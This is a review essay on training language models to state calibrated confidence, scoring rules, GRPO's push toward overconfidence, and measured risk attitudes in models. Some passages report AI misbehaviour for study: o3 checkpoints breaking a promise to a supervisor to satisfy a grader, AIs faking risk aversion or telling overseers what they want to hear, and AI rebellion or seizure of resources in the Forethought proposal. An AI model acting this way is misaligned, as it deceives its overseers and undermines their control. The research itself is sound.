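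Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. Their reward is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence. Training both means a model could get a perfect confidence score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0%, but the total reward for doing so is zero. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so answers more likely to be right always get a higher average reward. With the logarithmic score instead of the squared error, the average would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for p below about 0.65. The model would then get a higher average reward by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Bani-Harouni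 and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding the answer from the training updates.

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling confidences. After the model answers, they take the probability it gives to each of the tokens 0 to 100 as its next word, and compute the squared error averaged over those probabilities. Because this average is exact, ordinary fine-tuning can minimise it directly. They prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. On a coarse scale, the logarithmic score does not always favour the closest number. On the scale of 0 to 10 in *Rewarding Doubt*, with confidences clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, stating 10 scores better than stating 9 only if the answer is right more than 97.8% of the time. Under the quadratic score, the threshold is 95%.

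| Study | Model | ECE on the training task | Average ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues, questions over several documents | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
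| Li and colleagues | Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

Damani and colleagues compare their model with one trained only to be correct, while the other two teams compare theirs with the model before any such training. Calibration improved in every row. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, except for the model trained on mathematics. The average for *Rewarding Doubt* combines a large gain on medical questions (0.45 to 0.11) with no gain on commonsense questions (0.28 to 0.29).

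The reward seems to matter more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model they trained with a scoring rule had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, applies the idea to events in the news. The researchers took 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had the model GLM-4.5-Air forecast each at several dates before the outcome. At each date, the model searched an archive of articles published up to then and gave a probability for each possible outcome. Training reduced its squared error on later events, summed over the outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. When the researchers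 gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower. Better searching reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.02.

### Why the average makes training risk neutral

In all of these methods, the algorithm aims for the highest average score. For a report r on questions where the model is right with probability p, the expected advantage is

p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0) − baseline,

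and the spread between the two scores does not appear. In the analyst's case, with p = 0.75, the algorithm would therefore favour the truthful report over the safe report of 0.5, even though the truthful one scores much worse a quarter of the time. The spread makes single updates noisier, which can slow training down, but it does not change their average direction.

The model's own preferences, if it has any, do not affect this calculation. If the model starts out shading its reports towards 0.5, as a risk-averse analyst would, those reports receive a lower reward on average, so the algorithm makes them rarer. Training can change the habits that produce the model's reports, whereas the investor's payments do not change the analyst's utility function.

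Training removes a habit of misreporting confidence only if the algorithm can detect that other reports score better. A report that is off by 0.02 lowers the score by 0.0004 points on average, which noise can easily hide, and if the model never tries a different report, the algorithm has no other score to compare. Many pipelines also penalize the model for drifting away from its starting point. This penalty limits the correction of overconfident and cautious starting models equally, so it does not inherently favour safe reports.

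Risk neutrality in this sense describes the updates on the training questions. It does not determine how the trained model will choose between gambles or respond to a new scoring rule. For example, one model may have learned to report how often answers like the one it gave are right, while another may have learned to work out which number will score best. The two models give the same reports during training, but they could give different ones once the score changes or is removed.

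### Transformed scores

Developers often alter rewards to keep training stable. If a pipeline passes each score S through a function f, training maximises the average of f(S), just as an agent with utility function f would. Replacing u with f in the condition from the previous section gives the report that training favours.

Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one is harmless, because f is then a straight line. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, for example, rescale their reward to lie between −1 and 1. (A reward that takes only two values is safe under any increasing f, since a straight line passes through any two points, and paying in chances of a fixed prize relies on this.)

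A curved f has the same effects as a curved utility function. If a developer trained on the square root of the quadratic score, a model that is right 75% of the time would learn to report 69% confidence. Applying −exp(−R) to the total reward R of Damani and colleagues would distort the report more, because the point for correctness acts as an outside stake. The same model would then learn to report 52% confidence.

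Clipping bad scores has the opposite effect, since it reduces the penalty for a confident mistake. Ye and colleagues prove that the logarithmic score is no longer proper if the program treats probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001. That floor does little damage, because claiming certainty beats an honest report only for beliefs above about 0.997. With a floor of 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.76. If the pipeline raises all scores below −1 to −1, claiming certainty in the more likely outcome is best at every belief, so training would push the model to be maximally overconfident. Squashing the logarithmic score with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, has the same result.

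Some pipelines add risk aversion on purpose, though they aim at problems other than confidence. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, consider training with several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and one for completeness. An ordinary average lets a high score on one make up for a failure on another. They combine the M rewards Z₁, …, Z_M of a response into

−(1/k) ln[(1/M) Σ exp(−kZⱼ)],

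which for small k is roughly the mean minus k/2 times the variance. This is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent, with the separate rewards in place of equally likely outcomes. On a medical benchmark, the largest model they trained scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for averaging.

*RVPO* penalises the spread between the rewards for a single response, so it changes nothing when there is only one reward. Its effect on confidence depends on what the other rewards are. Suppose one reward is a point for correctness and the other is the quadratic score. When the answer is wrong, the formula gives most weight to the failed correctness reward, so the quadratic score has less influence just when it should penalise overconfidence. With k = 1, and leaving out the step in which *RVPO* first standardises each reward, a model that is right 75% of the time would learn to say 79%, so the risk-averse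 formula would make it overconfident.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train models to avoid rare but very harmful responses. In place of the average reward, they maximise the average over the worst fraction α of responses, a measure called conditional value at risk. For a single reward G, the quantity they maximise is

η − (1/α) max(η − G, 0),

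where η is a threshold that the method learns for each prompt. This is a concave utility function with a kink at η: gains above the threshold are worth nothing, and each point below it counts 1/α times. A user can choose α when running the model.

In their experiments, the same response always gets the same reward, so the worst fraction consists of bad responses. Under a scoring rule, it would also include honest reports that were unlucky. If a model gives only one report per question, luck alone would determine which outcomes fall in the worst fraction. With the quadratic score and α = 0.5, this model's best report would be 0.8 when the true chance is 0.9, and exactly 0.5 for every chance between 0.25 and 0.75. A pessimist who weights probabilities would give the same reports. A user who changed α would therefore change the model's stated probabilities even though the model had no new information.

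### Dividing by the spread of the group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, transforms the reward in a less obvious way. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division puts easy and hard questions on a similar scale, but in forecasting it also means that the resulting reward is no longer proper.

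All forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +1 and −1. The higher forecast gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, whatever the difference in score. If the event has probability p, the higher forecast's average advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/2. The algorithm then keeps favouring the higher forecast even when both are already too high.

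Larger groups behave in nearly the same way. Suppose the reports rᵢ lie close to their average m, with standard deviation s. Under the quadratic score, a report's reward differs from the group average by about

2(1 − m)(rᵢ − m) if the event happens, and −2m(rᵢ − m) if it does not.

The standard deviations of the rewards are about 2(1 − m)s and 2ms. Dividing by them leaves an advantage of (rᵢ − m)/s if the event happens and −(rᵢ − m)/s if it does not. The factors (1 − m) and m, which made the penalty for a miss grow with the confidence of the report, have cancelled. The expected advantages with and without the division are

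(2p − 1)(rᵢ − m)/s with it, and 2(p − m)(rᵢ − m) without it.

Because of the division, training keeps pushing the reports towards 0 or 1 instead of stopping once their average reaches p. To first order, the division turns the quadratic score into the improper score 1 − |r − x|. The same happens with any smooth, strictly proper rule, because the division removes the rule's slope.

Ye and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, the update in large groups points towards a distorted distribution. This distribution divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome (plus a small constant to avoid division by zero), then rescales the results to sum to 1. For two outcomes and closely spaced reports, the target odds equal the true odds times the odds the model currently reports. If the true probability is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, a model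 that honestly reports 0.75 gets a target of 9 to 1, or 0.90. Once it reports 0.90, the target becomes 27 to 1, or 0.96. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first found the problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes", and rewarded a minimal model with the logarithmic score for stating a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Under GRPO, the model learned to state 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for the rest. Its calibration error was 0.24, which matches the derivation. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answers marked 99% come true about 75% of the time. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the error was 0.002.

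They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing the activity of a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with division by the spread and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was about the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other algorithms that do not divide by the spread, PPO and RLOO, also gave errors of about 0.04. All of these runs used clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can move the model. Clipping did no harm because it does not change the score.

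Bereket and Leskovec explain the overconfidence as a feedback loop. While the model's reports are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, the rewards vary equally under both outcomes, so dividing them by their spread doesn't cause overconfidence. As the reports gather above 0.5, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The smaller penalty lets the reports rise further, which shrinks it again.

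Their remedy is to subtract the average and leave out the division. In a group of G responses, subtracting the average only scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G, so the honest report remains the best one. Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air with the quadratic and logarithmic scores. With both, the division made the forecasts steadily worse during training, although the model's top choice was right about as often. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme.

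The effect should be weaker when a model rates its own answers. Several attempts at one question may include both right and wrong answers, and in a large mixed group the rewards for both are divided by the same standard deviation. The division then changes how much the question counts, but not which confidence report is best. The problem returns in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because all the attempts share one outcome. Damani and colleagues used GRPO but removed the division, reasoning that this might help the model learn from cases where its confidence is badly off.

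### Whether training makes a model pursue the score

The risk attitude discussed so far belongs to the training pipeline, but a trained model could have its own if training taught it to care about scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for a related property. A model is reward-seeking, in the paper's terms, to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards.

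Ordinary behaviour does not show whether a model is trying to do what its developers want or to please the grader, because the two aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, since a capable model may recognise the test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate an AI described in them.

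They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers also looked at harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The average tendency to side with the grader against users or leadership grew over the run, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others.

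On the tasks tested, the late version's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, but these results do not show why. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

None of the tests involved reporting a probability. If the same tendency extended to confidence reports, a model would give the number it expected the grader to reward most. It would report its actual belief if it expected a proper scoring rule, and a higher number if it expected the grader to favour confident answers. The tests don't show whether such a model would also be risk averse about its score, because the documents varied which behaviour earned a reward but not the reward's size or odds. The same method could test this with documents that describe one scoring rule at different scales.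 A model that maximises its average score should give the same report at every scale, while one with CARA utility over scores should report closer to 0.5 as the scale grows.

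## Risk attitudes measured in language models

Researchers have offered language models many gambles, usually for invented money or tokens, to find out whether the models have risk attitudes of their own. Most current models choose the option that pays more on average. Many older models were risk averse, at least one leading model still is in some situations, and a little safety training can make a model more cautious. It is much less clear whether these risk attitudes affect the probabilities that models report.

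### Finding the certainty equivalent

Researchers usually measure risk attitudes by offering a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and varying the sure amount to find the point where the choice flips, called the certainty equivalent. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applied this method to nine current models and a number of earlier ones. The basic prompt offers the model either a fixed number of tokens, from 5 to 15, or a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers asked about each of the eleven amounts 50 times and fitted a curve to how often the model chose the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which that curve crosses 50%. For a risk-averse model, it is below 10, the gamble's average payoff.

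The one-token steps limit the test's precision. A sure 10 tokens equals the gamble's average payoff, so a risk-neutral model may pick either. If it gambles at 9 and always takes the sure amount at 10, its fitted certainty equivalent is about 9.5. An agent with CARA utility and θ = 0.3, measured for payments of up to 20 tokens, would make the same eleven choices, and the test cannot distinguish between values of θ from 0 to about 0.4. Under a quadratic score that pays up to 20 tokens, a forecaster with θ = 0.4 reports a belief of 0.75 as 0.72, so a model that looks risk neutral on this test could still report probabilities slightly closer to 0.5 than it believes.

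### The trend towards risk neutrality

The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models have risen steadily towards the average payoff. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues treat the last figure as risk neutral, which makes sense given the tie at 10. The trend was less regular for the smaller models. The smallest model's certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within about half a token of neutrality.

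The researchers also asked four leading models the question in dozens of different wordings. Some versions listed the options in a table or in computer code. Others imitated a legal contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel, or added a remark such as that the user's poker group would see the answer. With the most variable fifth of the versions excluded, GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent did not change, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 changed by up to 0.9 tokens. Opus 5 also varied more when the prompt stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for the other three. One sentence of the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable, which contradicts these figures.

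Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models give such steady answers because they calculate the expected value and act on it. Early models came closer to 10 when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. Older models could usually do the arithmetic, but they more often let the story in the prompt outweigh the numbers. The researchers analysed explanations from 14 older and newer models. For 11 of them, at least 93% of the replies in which the model chose the lower average still stated an expected value, and that value was rarely wrong. Among replies in which the model chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

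Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found similar behaviour in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned before answering. They varied the odds as well as the prizes, which let them estimate a utility function and a probability weighting function. Both were close to straight lines, and the model switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount.

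Emotional prompts changed this result sharply. When the researchers had the model play a frightened character, it almost never gambled, and as an angry character it took gambles that paid less on average than the sure amount. They also induced fear by adding a pattern to the model's internal activations, which made it more cautious but left it more responsive to the payoffs. With both methods, fear made the utility function concave. The frightened character also gave even high probabilities little weight, much like the pessimist discussed earlier, who reports exactly 0.5 for a range of beliefs. A measurement taken under a neutral prompt may therefore not hold when the model plays a role.

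### Stakes, beneficiaries and refusals

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues used a gamble with dollar payoffs and raised its average payoff from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the average. This shortfall grew from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The certainty equivalents of two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average throughout.

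The two simplest utility functions do not fit this pattern. With constant relative risk aversion and no other wealth, the percentage would be the same at all stakes. With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), an agent as cautious as Opus 5 at $10 would value the $10 million gamble at barely more than its worst outcome, which is 50% below its average. If these models treated scoring-rule payments the same way they treat gambles, larger payments would distort their reports more, but only gradually.

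Some models are more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. When the tokens had no purpose, Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a person. The certainty equivalent of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens also fell when they had a purpose, by about half a token when they would earn it more processors and by about one token when they would determine how strongly an intervention steered it towards helpful behaviour. GPT-5.6 gave the same answers in all of these cases.

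It becomes hard to tell whether a cautious choice reflects an attitude to risk when the scenario is realistic. In one such scenario, an AI system can gain the right to make a share of its decisions without human review. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14% over an even chance of 80% or 10%, which averages 45%. Its stated reasons were that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. An agent that sees no benefit in more autonomy would make the same choice even if it were risk neutral about the things it does value.

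The results for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, are even harder to interpret because it often refused to answer. It refused every question about its own tokens, including those where the tokens had no purpose, and 69% of the questions that asked it to choose tokens for a person. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first but only 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main comparisons and describe its refusals as more extreme risk aversion. But refusing to answer is different from choosing the sure amount, and the effect of the order suggests that particular wordings triggered a safety filter.

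### Side effects of safety training

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, argue that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it more risk averse. They began by giving 50 models five tests, including questions about how the model sees itself and several investment decisions. In one test, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it on an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet $9.56 on average, GPT-4o $3.39 and Google's small Gemma 2 9B nothing. Models that ranked higher on a public safety leaderboard tended to be more cautious, but the ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation in two of the tests.

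To test for cause and effect, the researchers fine-tuned five models on 178 question-and-answer pairs that demonstrated the three qualities. They estimate that each 10% rise in a model's score on ethics questions reduced its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%, depending on the test. Mistral 7B, which had little earlier safety training, changed the most. After training on all the pairs, its average bet in the $10 test fell from $5.65 to $1.05, and it bet nothing when the sums were ten or a hundred times as large.

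Training on one quality at a time gave less consistent results. All three of these versions of Mistral described themselves as risk averse in every reply, and all three bet less than the original in the $10 test. But when they divided money between a stock fund and government bonds, the version trained to be helpful and the version trained to be honest put more into stocks (6.9 and 6.3 out of 10) than the original did (5.8). If the training had only made the model's utility function more concave, the results of both investment tests should have moved in the same direction.

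The version trained on all three qualities was more cautious in every test, but in the investment tests it gave nearly the same answers whatever risk attitude it was told to adopt. It bet nothing in the $10 test whether it was instructed to be risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. Only its rating of its own willingness to take risks followed the instructions, at 6.2, 5.0 and 4.1 out of 10. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the training creates a lasting aversion to risk, but it may also have made the model worse at applying such instructions to its choices, or taught it a few stock answers. They compared each fine-tuned model only with its original, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the ethical content from that of fine-tuning on a few short conversations. The estimate of 2% to 8% is also based on only five models.

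### Model generation or method

Ouyang and colleagues found that models ranged from very cautious to very bold, while Mikaelson and colleagues found most current models close to risk neutral. The age of the models explains part of the difference. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the same 21 scenarios to an older and a newer model from each of seven families. On their scale, where 0.5 is risk neutral and 0 means always taking the sure amount, the older models averaged between 0.17 (GPT-4o) and 0.46 (DeepSeek V3). In every family except GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the newer model chose the option with the lower average payoff less often. Because both models in each family got the same questions, the method cannot explain these changes.

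Results still depend on the method, especially on whether the model reasons before it answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked for only a number and avoided prompting for reasoning, in case it altered the preferences they wanted to measure. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models bet on which colour of box hid a coin, with the odds shown. GPT-4o generally bet less than half of its points and Gemini 1.5 Pro less than 30%, while the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% at all odds. The paper describes these two reasoning models as strongly risk seeking. But in the standard version of this game, a correct guess wins as much as a wrong one loses. If that was true here, a risk-neutral player would bet the maximum whenever the odds were better than even, so the two models may simply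 have been maximising expected value.

Reasoning cannot explain the whole trend either. Mikaelson and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning for the whole series of OpenAI models and averaged over prompts that did and did not ask for an explanation, yet the newer full-size models were still closer to neutral. More safety training doesn't always bring more caution either, unless GPT-5.6 had less of it than GPT-4.1, which seems unlikely. The difference between GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 suggests that developers' training choices matter, though nobody has yet identified which ones.

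Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, warn that some models may not follow any simple utility function. They fitted a wide range of functions to the lottery choices of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested how well each function predicted new choices. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60% of those of a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B, barely better than a coin toss. A researcher could still calculate a risk-aversion coefficient for the second model, but it would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Poor predictions do not necessarily mean that a model chose irrationally, because some of the lotteries had equal average payoffs, and a risk-neutral model has no reason to choose one of these over another.

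Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, report more stable risk attitudes than the other studies suggest. They had six models steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money. Each time, the model rated the danger and then chose an action on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Five of the models ranked in the same order of aggressiveness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

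These findings are compatible with those of Mikaelson and colleagues, because all the models can become more or less cautious while their order stays the same. Having the model rate the danger first also helps to distinguish a model that estimates a higher risk from one that accepts less risk. But a model that sends a mildly ill patient straight to a doctor may assign a large loss to a missed emergency, so the choice does not show that its utility function is concave. The method also assumes that the stated rating is the model's belief, and that assumption is in doubt when a model reports its confidence.

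### From tokens to stated confidence

If a model valued points from a scoring rule exactly as it values tokens, we could use its certainty equivalent to predict its report. The table does this for several results from Mikaelson and colleagues, assuming CARA utility and a quadratic rule that pays up to 20 tokens. Each certainty equivalent could be off by up to half a token because it was measured in one-token steps.

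| Model | Certainty equivalent | Implied θ | Report for a belief of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| Opus 5, for itself | 9.10 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Opus 5, for a person | 7.98 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K3, for a person | 7.76 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

We have little reason to think that models value points and tokens alike. Mikaelson and colleagues note that a certainty equivalent reflects both an agent's attitude to risk and how much it values having more of the good. Someone who turns down a gamble for a large sum may dislike risk or have no use for so much money. Under expected utility theory, a forecaster's report depends only on the shape of its utility over the score, whatever the reason for that shape. But the shape for one good is weak evidence of the shape for another. A person could be very cautious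 with her savings and still value every point in an exam equally.

A model's habit of calculating averages should help if a developer announces a proper scoring rule and the model works out which report will earn the most. The habit matters less if the model states its confidence without this calculation, as it might after training that rewarded calibrated answers.

The tests also state the odds, whereas a model reporting its confidence has to judge for itself how likely its answer is to be right. In one experiment, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and a gamble with unknown odds. It strongly preferred the known chance, even under a neutral prompt. Since the options had the same average payoff, even a slight dislike of unknown odds could produce this result. Such a dislike could still pull a model's confidence reports towards 0.5, even if the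 model were risk neutral about gambles with known odds, as with the agent of Chambers and colleagues that judges each report by its worst expected payment.

Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so their results also don't settle whether the models' choices reflect probability weighting. A model with linear utility that treats 50% as 50% but 90% as 80% would look risk neutral on their test, yet under the quadratic score it would report a belief of 0.9 as 0.8. Tak and colleagues found almost no such weighting in Qwen3-4B, while Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that all five of their models exaggerated high and low probabilities more than people did. But they got that estimate by fitting a formula to bets, and a model that bets heavily at all odds can appear to treat a 60% chance as nearly certain.

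### Forecasts of company investment

The closest evidence on forecasts comes from another part of Ouyang and colleagues' study. They took 9,348 transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019, in which managers discuss results with investors, and gave them to the original and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. For each section of a transcript, the model predicted how the company would change its capital spending over the next year, and the researchers converted the answer to a score from −1 (a substantial decrease) to 1 (a substantial increase). The average score was 0.124 for the original model. It was 0.050 after training for harmlessness, 0.043 for helpfulness, 0.009 for honesty and 0.001 for all three together.

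Ouyang and colleagues interpret the lower scores as excessive caution, but risk aversion is a doubtful explanation. Nobody told the models that a scoring rule would reward or penalise their forecasts, so hedging had no obvious benefit. A risk-averse forecaster would also tend to move all the forecasts towards the safe answer while keeping the companies in roughly the same order. Here the order changed almost completely, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the original model's scores and those of the version trained on all three qualities.

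A simpler explanation may be the scoring method, which counted an answer of "no information is provided" as zero, the same as a forecast of no change. A model that gave this answer more often would have an average closer to zero without being cautious. The version trained on all three qualities scored zero on at least half of the calls. The fine-tuning may also have damaged its ability to read tone, since its score on a separate sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. Ouyang and colleagues mention this drop as a possible source of pessimism. They also tested five models on 500 transcripts, asking them to answer as an outside investor and as a manager of the company. The fine-tuned versions scored close to zero in both roles, which would also happen if they usually answered that there was no information.

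The versions of Mistral trained on a single quality also gave lower scores than the original, but their scores predicted the companies' actual spending two quarters later more reliably. The scores of the version trained on all three qualities had no statistically significant relationship with spending. If that version had only been lowering its scores out of caution, those scores should still have contained some of the information in the original model's scores.

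## Models trained on purpose to be risk averse

The developers of the models in the previous section did not set out to give them a risk attitude. In Forethought's report, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should consider deliberately training models to be risk averse, as a protection in case an AI turns out to have goals its developers did not intend. If the training works, it will also affect what these models report when a scoring rule determines their reward.

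### The case for risk-averse AIs

If an AI with such goals is risk neutral in resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the world's resources, its developer would have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it cooperating. An AI with CARA utility and α = 0.01 per dollar would accept far less, because its utility levels off after a few hundred dollars. Owning the universe is worth barely more to it than owning $1,000. Forethought calculates that this AI would prefer a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of controlling everything. That amount is about 10 cents a day if paid as a wage. The deal fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developer is to pay.

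Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA partly because a CARA agent does not become bolder as it earns more. Trainers can also tell which choice to reward without knowing what the AI already owns or expects to receive. And a CARA agent that refuses a favourable gamble once will also refuse a series of a hundred independent gambles of the same kind, whereas some other risk-averse agents would accept the series.

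Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. With α = 0.1, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating. Much less risk aversion might still be enough, though at α = 0.000001 the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a very capable AI.

The proposal concerns resources the AI could use, such as money and computing time. In the method of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the training algorithm avoids low rewards, and the model need not have any preferences about resources.

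### Acting risk neutrally for someone else

Companies usually want their investments managed with little regard to risk. Forethought argues that a very cautious AI could still manage them this way, because it would be risk averse only about its own resources, and the right payment scheme can make it act risk neutrally with someone else's. Hedge funds do something similar when they design bonuses for traders who are cautious with their own money.

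A small example shows how this could work. An AI with α = 0.01 manages a project that will earn its owner a profit W of between zero and $1 million, and the owner pays it

−100 ln(1 − W/2,000,000) dollars.

The AI receives $28.77 for a profit of half a million and $69.31 for a full million. By the CARA formula, an even chance of $69.31 or nothing is worth $28.77 to it. It is therefore indifferent between a certain half million for the owner and a coin toss for a million, just as a risk-neutral manager would be. The payment grows faster than the profit, which offsets the falling value of each extra dollar to the AI. But the owner has to know α. If the true value were 0.02, the AI would still prefer the certain half million.

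On the forum LessWrong, Alex Mallen objected to Forethought's report, arguing that payment can only elicit work as good as the payer can measure. This limit would matter most for AI safety research, where bad work can look good. Steven Byrnes added that an AI paid only when people accept its plan has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Thornley answered that the AI should get its basic wage for following instructions, whether or not anyone accepts its plan, plus a bonus later if the work proves good.

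Paying for honest confidence raises the same difficulty, because nobody can compute the score until the answer is known. But a long wait or some doubt about payment need not distort the report. If the chance of being paid depends on neither the report nor the answer, an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the same report it would if payment were immediate and certain, although it has less to gain from choosing well.

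Other commenters doubted that the risk aversion would survive outside training. Mallen suggested that an AI might fake it. Another commenter worried that an AI with hidden goals could become too cautious to accept any deal. Thornley said he was not confident that risk aversion would carry over to very different situations, but he thought the chances were good enough to make it worth pursuing. Forethought is optimistic mainly because many degrees of risk aversion would do and trainers can easily tell which choices to reward. Models may also learn it quickly. In one earlier experiment, GPT-4o chose cautiously after a single pass over 32 examples.

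### From small gambles to enormous ones

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to very large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B only on gambles with prizes of up to $100, with CARA at α = 0.01 as the target, then tested it on gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the largest gambles, one option represented cooperating with people for a modest payment and another represented a risky rebellion.

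The original model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time, and fine-tuning on worked examples of the target choices raised this to about 70%. Adding examples in which several options were tied for best did not change that figure. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation, gave 52%, and adding a pattern to the model's internal activations gave 39%. (A workshop abstract, also titled *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, reports 65%, 67% and 46% for the three training methods.) The researchers found similar effects in four other models but concluded that the caution was not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard.

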